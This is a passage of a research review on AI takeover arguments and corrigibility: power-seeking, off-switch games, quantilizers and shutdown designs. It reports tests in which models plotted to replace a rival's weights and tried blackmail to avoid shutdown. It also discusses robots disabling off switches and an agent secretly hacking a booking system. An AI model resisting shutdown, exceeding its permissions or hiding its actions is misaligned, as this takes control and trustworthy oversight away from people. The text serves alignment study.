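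The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is still some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. We often can't rank options by power without knowing a system's goal, for example when one option might bring more money and another more information. But a system with nearly absolute power can bring about almost any outcome, so taking such power would serve almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best for systems with a good chance of gaining such power, which fits Carlsmith's view that the classic argument works best when takeover is easy.

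Tarsney does not regard this as a complete argument for catastrophe. A complete argument would also have to show that it is hard to know, before releasing a system, whether training has removed its tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman system that sought power would be a danger to humanity. He says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

### How much power, and at what price?

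Even a system that seeks power may not seek enough to destroy humanity. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. Most people want some power, few would do serious harm to get it, and very few try to rule the world. The argument works only if AI systems resemble the people who try to rule the world.

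A slightly wrong objective wouldn't necessarily lead to human extinction. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned by most definitions, but nobody would expect it to disempower humanity. He thinks the argument works only if the objective contains one of two more serious errors. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs this harm.

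The green tea example is reassuring partly because the system needs people to drink the tea. A small error can be more dangerous when an objective has no limit. Suppose a system counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 points and each new mathematical proof as a gain of one millionth of a point. A hundred million proofs are worth only 100 points, which doesn't outweigh the loss, but ten billion are worth 10,000 points, which does. Even a tiny value per item can therefore outweigh a large harm if the system can produce enough items and its objective keeps rewarding more of them. Capping the proofs' total value below 1,000 points would prevent this.

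Thorstad thinks existing examples of faulty objectives fall far short of the errors his critics need for their argument, and that many involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that GPT-4o understood the request, but it doesn't show how a more powerful system would act.

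The philosopher Rory Svarc makes a similar objection by comparing AI systems to nation states. States often have conflicting goals and seek power, but they don't usually destroy their rivals. A state may also care at least modestly about the welfare of people in other countries. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who had argued that alignment could well fail, are sympathetic to this but see two differences. First, fear of retaliation partly restrains states, but this requires rivals of roughly comparable power, and people might be unable to deter a much more powerful AI system. Second, the three philosophers are considering risks over thousands of years, and states might cause human extinction in that time too.

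They add that a system's circumstances matter as well as its goals. If people constantly replaced AI systems with better models, took the products of their work and blocked most of their goals, a system that valued its survival would have more reason to turn against people. Cappelen and colleagues also cite recent tests of leading models. In one, a model planned to replace a competitor's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) with its own. In another, Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These tests show that current models will sometimes act against the people in charge of them, but not that they would want to rule or kill everyone.

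Cappelen and colleagues treat instrumental convergence as one consideration among several, so they do not need such a strong conclusion. They say it only has to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. This is easier to defend than Bostrom's claim about the default outcome, but by itself it gives little reason to expect extinction.

### Would a little concern for people be enough?

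An AI system that has taken over might still kill people, either because they could threaten its control, for example by building a rival, or because it could use the materials and energy they depend on. The threat from people shrinks as the system's control becomes more secure, but its demand for resources might not.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI modelled this demand in 2015, and Thorstad examines their work in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). They divide the universe into regions, and the system can move resources between them. If the system's objective doesn't depend on what happens in a region, it will strip that region whenever this allows it to achieve more elsewhere. If the objective does depend on the region, the system can lose at most some amount c from any change there, and it will still take the region's resources if it can gain more than c by using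 them elsewhere.

Whether people survive then depends on how c compares with the value of the resources they use. Paul Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, argued in exchanges with Soares in 2023 that a very small amount of concern could be enough for people to survive, because sparing them would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. Many people care at least slightly about the wishes of weaker creatures, and systems trained on human writing and behaviour might acquire some of this concern.

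The arithmetic supports Christiano's argument. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If a system values all the Sun's energy at one point, it would give up less than a billionth of a point by leaving the Earth its sunlight, so valuing people's survival at a billionth of a point would be enough. The actual loss would be larger, because the system might want the Earth's materials early on, or lose time working around people. But it would still be a minute fraction of what the system could eventually control.

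In April 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. The struggle for control could kill people even if the winner preferred to keep them alive.

Soares replied that concern for others doesn't automatically come with intelligence or a complicated set of values. A system might care slightly about something that resembles human welfare, but living people who get what they want might not be the best way to satisfy that concern. People's fondness for dogs, for example, led them to breed the pug, a popular animal that often struggles to breathe. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's simplest model, too, a system that gives more weight to the region where people live still rearranges it to suit its own preferences.

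Yudkowsky gave a different reply in 2024, pointing out that the billionaire Bernard Arnault would not give you $77 merely because it is as small a share of his wealth as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. He is right that even a small sacrifice needs a motive, but Christiano's argument never relied only on the sacrifice being small. Rich people do give money to causes they care about, and the dispute is over whether an AI would care about humanity.

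Thorstad makes a related objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. He says they don't explain why designers would give a low weight to the region where people live, and he thinks setting a high one would be simple. It is simple in the model, where the weight is a number that someone types in, but nobody knows how to set such a number directly in a trained neural network. The disagreement is therefore again about how accurately training can instil values, though survival might require much less accuracy than a good future does.

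A system that cared slightly about people, in the right way, could leave them alive on Earth and take everything else. Humanity would survive, but it would lose control of its future and probably most of the value that future could have held.

### Several systems instead of one

The balance of power might protect people even if no single system cared enough about them. Leonard Dung, another philosopher who responded to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, suggested that aligned AI systems could restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a further way humanity could survive and give a simple model of it.

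Suppose any given superintelligence has an even chance of being aligned. If a single system dominates the world, people have an even chance of surviving. If there are many systems, about half will be aligned. If these bargain with the others, people survive and the aligned systems control about half of all resources. Most people would prefer this to an even chance of either extinction or aligned control of all resources.

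But the systems might fight instead of bargaining. A few misaligned systems might be able to kill everyone even if most of the others tried to stop them. Aligned systems might also be weaker, if making a system safe makes it less capable. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say whether one system or many would be safer. And if similar training gave all the systems the same fault, there would be no aligned half to bargain on our behalf.

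Carlsmith notes that competition can reduce the incentive for a takeover because allies have to share the rewards. If ten systems with different goals took over together and divided everything equally, each would get a tenth. A system whose score is proportional to its resources would then join only if it valued a human-run world at less than 0.1 on the earlier scale. This protection works only if no system can take over alone.

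Competition would not obviously improve the future if none of the competitors shared our values. Carlsmith imagines a universe divided among systems that make paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks, which would be no better for us than paperclips alone. Different goals can sometimes be satisfied together. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red, another wants everything to be a cube, and red cubes satisfy both. But even these two will conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to reach agreements and act like a single agent, in which case people would gain little from rivalry between them. Carlsmith replies that this prediction about real behaviour needs its own evidence.

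Many people still feel that a world of rivals would be healthier than a world with one ruler. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but hasn't found a convincing explanation for it. Perhaps rivals would stop each other from optimising to the extreme, or their interactions would create something valuable that none of them intended.

### When a near miss is worse than a wide one

Brian Tomasik, a researcher who writes about how to reduce suffering, has argued that a smaller error could be worse than a larger one. A paperclip maximiser has no use for people, so it would probably kill them. A system with nearly human values might keep enormous numbers of people, or minds like theirs, but treat them wrongly. For example, it might value keeping people alive but give no weight to pain. A system whose objective was right in every detail except for a reversed sign, like the one in OpenAI's 2019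 accident, might seek out what people most want to avoid.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh suggested to Cappelen and colleagues that AI might leave humanity alive but permanently miserable. They replied that a system competing with people for resources would have little reason to stop there. If it gained by reducing them to bare subsistence, it would presumably gain more by letting them die. A system that wanted people to exist for its own reasons would have a motive to keep them alive that ordinary competition lacks.

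A toy model shows what Tomasik's argument depends on. Let x measure how close a system's values are to ours, from 0 to 1, and suppose the number of people it keeps is proportional to x. The total value of the future is then x times the average quality of a life, which can be negative. Quality is 2x − 1 in the "gentle" version and 10x − 9 in the "steep" version, so lives in the latter become bad much sooner as the system's values move away from ours.

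| Closeness to human values (x) | Total value, gentle version | Total value, steep version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.13 | −1.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | −0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both versions, getting closer to human values over some range makes the future worse than extinction, which scores 0. A system at 0.8 is much better than one that cares nothing for people in the gentle version, but worse than such a system in the steep version. Nobody has evidence for either curve, and real values can't be measured on a single scale.

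Tomasik's argument is among the most speculative in this debate. It depends on a system that takes control and keeps it, an error that leaves an objective giving weight to people's existence but not to how they live, and a view of ethics on which great suffering is worse than an empty universe. The objective must also be badly wrong about at least one thing, even if it is right about most others. If every possible future had nearly the right score, the 2ε bound would rule out a future of mass suffering whenever a good one was available. Nobody has estimated how likely training is to produce such an error in a system powerful enough to act on it.

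## Can an AI system be designed to tolerate errors in its objective?

Extinction and lasting misery both require a system that keeps pursuing a wrong objective when people would want it to stop. Russell's remedy is to build machines that never treat an objective as final. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind this approach:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
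2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Researchers call this arrangement an assistance game. A person and a machine each choose actions, and both are scored by the person's utility function, but only the person knows what that function is. Nobody has to write the objective down, because the machine learns about it from what the person does, including trying to switch the machine off.

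### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, studies a very simple case. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but the robot doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational person allows the action only if U is not negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so

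E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the highest value the robot can expect without waiting for the person's decision. If U is equally likely to be +10 or −10, acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad.

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch working only because the person's decision carries information about U, the value of the robot's action. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for the person is worth 6, because the person will switch the robot off if U is −10. If a coin toss controlled the switch, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and act.

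This robot improves on the one whose only objective is to fetch coffee, because it treats the off switch as a source of guidance rather than an obstacle.

### When the machine stops asking

The result depends on how good the advice is. The table uses the same two possible values, +10 and −10, and shows what each choice is worth as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who errs 5% of the time |
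|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With the fallible judge, the robot acts alone once its confidence passes 95%. Sometimes this is the right behaviour. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

In the table, a robot that has learned nearly all it can and is 99% confident gains only 0.1 from deferring to even a perfect judge, so it would act alone if waiting would lose more than that. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right preferences, but if it is confident and wrong, it stops deferring when people most need the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot with another way to learn about preferences might disable the switch first, then gather the information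 and decide.

People lie about what they want, sometimes even to themselves, and a small chance of a wrong answer can lead an AI system to act without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant treats every value to her from −10 to 90 as equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the expected value of asking is 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If the range is −1 to 99 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.01%.

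An assistant with sensible initial beliefs might be right to ignore Alice. But Neth argues that those beliefs, which statisticians call a prior, are presumably as hard to specify as the objective. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the objective. The stakes could also be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows Russell's example of a machine with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine were confident enough that people would approve, it might go ahead without asking.

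Neth's other objection is that a machine may choose not to learn. The proof assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact revision takes too much computation in complex problems, and a machine that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence that could be misleading. Neth argues that assumptions strong enough to prove that AI will be beneficial may not hold for real machines, while weaker assumptions prove little. A machine might still defer nearly always, but he thinks a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic, and he sees no good reason to expect failures to be extremely rare.

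### Mistakes in the machinery of learning

The machine's designers can also make mistakes when programming it to learn preferences. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through a game with such a mistake. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for this kind of assistance game.) In the game, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have reversed a sign, as OpenAI's did in 2019, so that the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

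A machine with this fault takes the risky action whatever the person says. As a result, the person loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers their average payoff by 2.5. All the other games together can't raise the average by that much. Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, because the faulty machine still assigns a higher value to carrying on than to stopping.

Carey then tries several repairs:

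- The programmers hard-code obedience to the button. The person can now order the safe action and press the button if the machine disobeys, so the game is worth 0.9 on average. But if the machine can find a route that avoids the button, it takes it.
- They give the machine a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when it is working properly, and is useless.
- They pay it exactly what it would lose by shutting down. It no longer resists at the button, but any slight gain from avoiding the button altogether, such as reusing its parts, is enough to bring the problem back.

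Carey says a wrong prior could cause the same failures. Suppose a machine starts by assigning a 1% probability to a person disliking its plan, and assumes that people report their true opinion nine times out of ten. Three objections in a row raise the probability to about 88%. If it had started at zero, or if the machine assumed that people object at random, no number of objections would have raised it. So the designers no longer have to write down what people want, but they do have to get roughly right both the range of preferences the machine treats as possible and its account of how people express them.

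### How wrong can the model of people be?

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. It requires a model of how people act on their aims. Researchers usually assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often, but not always. People are also short-sighted, overconfident and forgetful, so the model is always somewhat wrong.

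Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences are very far from the ones the machine infers. They construct this person by changing the behaviour at exactly the actions the machine observed. Like the thin spike in the theorem by Cross and colleagues, this example proves that a terrible case exists, but not that it will occur in practice.

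Their other main result is more encouraging:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

The model's error is the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts. The number c comes from a condition on behaviour called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to choose vanilla. When the condition holds, halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, though they give a simple navigation task that doesn't.

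They tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and with ten real people who played *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. The real players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers made the machine's model more like these players, its inferences steadily improved, and no small error in the model produced a terrible result. But the machine had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and human values are much harder to summarise. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that some environments greatly magnify small disagreements about reward.

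Other researchers are less optimistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that two reward functions can be very dissimilar even when the ordinary mathematical distance between them is small. This weakens any guarantee based on that distance, for the same reason that a low count of disagreements can include one enormous mistake.

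Misunderstanding human irrationality seems to be worse than the irrationality itself. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a machine that knows how someone is irrational can sometimes learn more from them than from a rational person. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the machine's inferences far more than the irrationality alone did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further off, and that machine concludes that the small one is nearly as good.

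The machine can also be wrong about what options a person had. Suppose someone buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A machine that assumes they saw both may infer that they like paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) reports that in the most extreme case, the machine treats the person's choice as the worst option available and moves towards the opposite of what they want. Some of these mistakes do much less harm than others, so designers might prefer to risk the less harmful ones.

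Anca Dragan, who worked on the off-switch game and later led safety work at Google DeepMind, still favours making machines uncertain about their objectives but has described the limits of this approach. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Dragan said that uncertainty helps when training leaves a question open. For example, if people approve of a little persuasion, a machine should not conclude that they would approve of a lot. But uncertainty doesn't correct feedback that is consistently wrong. Suppose a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the machine hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees the booking but not the hack, and gives a thumbs-up.

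Russell's remedy therefore moves much of the specification problem into the prior and the model of the human. This has an advantage, because people can compare a model of behaviour with actual behaviour. But a model that predicts behaviour perfectly may still be wrong about values. Cross and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal what an irrational agent wants. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing. Both explanations predict the same purchases, but a machine built to help would act very differently depending on which it accepted.

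### Changing the objective along the way

Another approach is to accept that the objective will be wrong and limit the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled how optimizing a proxy drives neglected attributes to their minimum, and examined two ways to prevent this.

One approach is to forbid the robot from changing anything its proxy leaves out. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, a robot that maximises happiness alone, starting with 3 of each, ends with no beauty and a total of 4.25. If it has to leave beauty at 3, it can only use spare resources to increase happiness, and it stops at a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. Because beauty can't fall, every gain in happiness raises the total. But the designers must tell the robot not to affect things they may never have thought of.

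The other way is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Without any assumptions about how the robot behaves between inspections, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a lot of one thing for a tiny gain in another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources. They prove that people can then guarantee an improvement, at least for small changes, by including in the proxy the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resources. People choose a new proxy as the situation changes.

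Suppose the world starts with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, for a total value of 6, and the robot maximises happiness at the expense of beauty. The total value first rises, reaching 6.64 when the two are equal, and then falls. If the robot gives up a tenth of a unit of beauty between inspections, people can stop it very near the peak value. If it gives up all four units before the first inspection, the total value will already have fallen to 4.25.

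Combining the two methods works better still. At each step, people let the robot trade only between the attribute where resources do the most good and the one where they do the least, with everything else held fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually leads to the best possible state. But people have to know which attributes those are, the robot has to move slowly enough for them to keep up, and it must not interfere when they change its proxy. An intelligence explosion would threaten the second condition, and resistance to correction would threaten the third.

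### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a way to limit how hard a system optimises. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the method as ranking these actions by the system's objective and drawing one at random from the top fraction, q.

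No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the base distribution

This holds even for harms that the designers never thought of. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, the outcome the agent ranks highest is a crash. Suppose again that the crash has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in the base distribution and the other three outcomes are equally likely. A maximiser crashes the trains every time. A quantilizer with q at 10% crashes them 1% of the time and otherwise picks the second-ranked outcome, in which both trains go straight on. Its average value to people is 0.89, higher than the base distribution's 0.67.

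The designer has to choose q without knowing how rare the disaster is. With q at 1%, the chance of a crash rises to 10%, and with q at 0.1%, a crash is certain. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so a system that runs a 1% risk at each of 100 junctions has a 63% chance of causing at least one crash. If the base distribution is already dangerous, the guarantee gives little protection.

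The loss in performance depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) speculates that in one example, a quantilizing agent would have to give up only about 20% of its observed reward to choose among a wide range of winning strategies. But if only one plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q at 10% would choose it at most once in 100,000 attempts. The method therefore suits familiar tasks much better than the unprecedented ones that Jenner and Treutlein expect people to want from advanced AI.

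### A smaller target

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed criteria for corrigibility in 2015. In Carey's summary, a corrigible system shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, and has no incentive to stop people pressing the button or to press it itself. It creates other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

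This looks like a much smaller target than the whole of human values. A system could have odd ideas about justice or boredom and still stop when told to, and people could then correct them. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a similar case for systems that follow instructions safely.

Even this narrower goal has proved difficult to define. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three approaches: making a system indifferent to shutdown, making it act as if shutdown will never happen, or making it uncertain about its reward, as in assistance games. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents that meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause the shutdown button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves, for a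 general class of decision problems, that an agent maximising a single stream of reward cannot meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every case.

The 2025 paper proposes several rewards in strict order of priority. The system considers its task only when choosing among actions that score equally well on safety, so it would never choose a less safe action to do the task better. This would settle the dispute between Loosemore and Yudkowsky about whether a system would break a rule to get better results, provided that developers could build such a system and had defined the safety rewards correctly. Developers would have to decide, for instance, whether talking the operator out of pressing the button counts as interfering with it.

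Carey prefers a design that relies on as few parts of the system as possible being correct. He recommends a shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is small and simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The system would need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, even if its objective, its prior and its list of possible actions were all wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible within an assistance game, but he does not supply one.

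### What the safeguards cost

Critics can reply that each of these designs either reduces performance or relies on something that developers must specify correctly, and most do both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the first problem in their own model, where a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to defer to people but is less useful to them. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, so deference may reduce its usefulness most in the complicated jobs where people would most like help.

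The second half of the reply is right that a quantilizer needs a safe base distribution and a sensible q, and that Carey's module needs correct code, but neither needs a complete account of human values. People can examine a short program line by line, which they can't do with everything they care about. Combining safeguards can also help, since a quantilizer with an off switch causes a lasting disaster only if both safeguards fail. If each failed independently in 1% of cases, both would fail in one case in 10,000. That calculation doesn't hold if a capable system can look for plans that defeat both at once, because the failures are then no longer independent.
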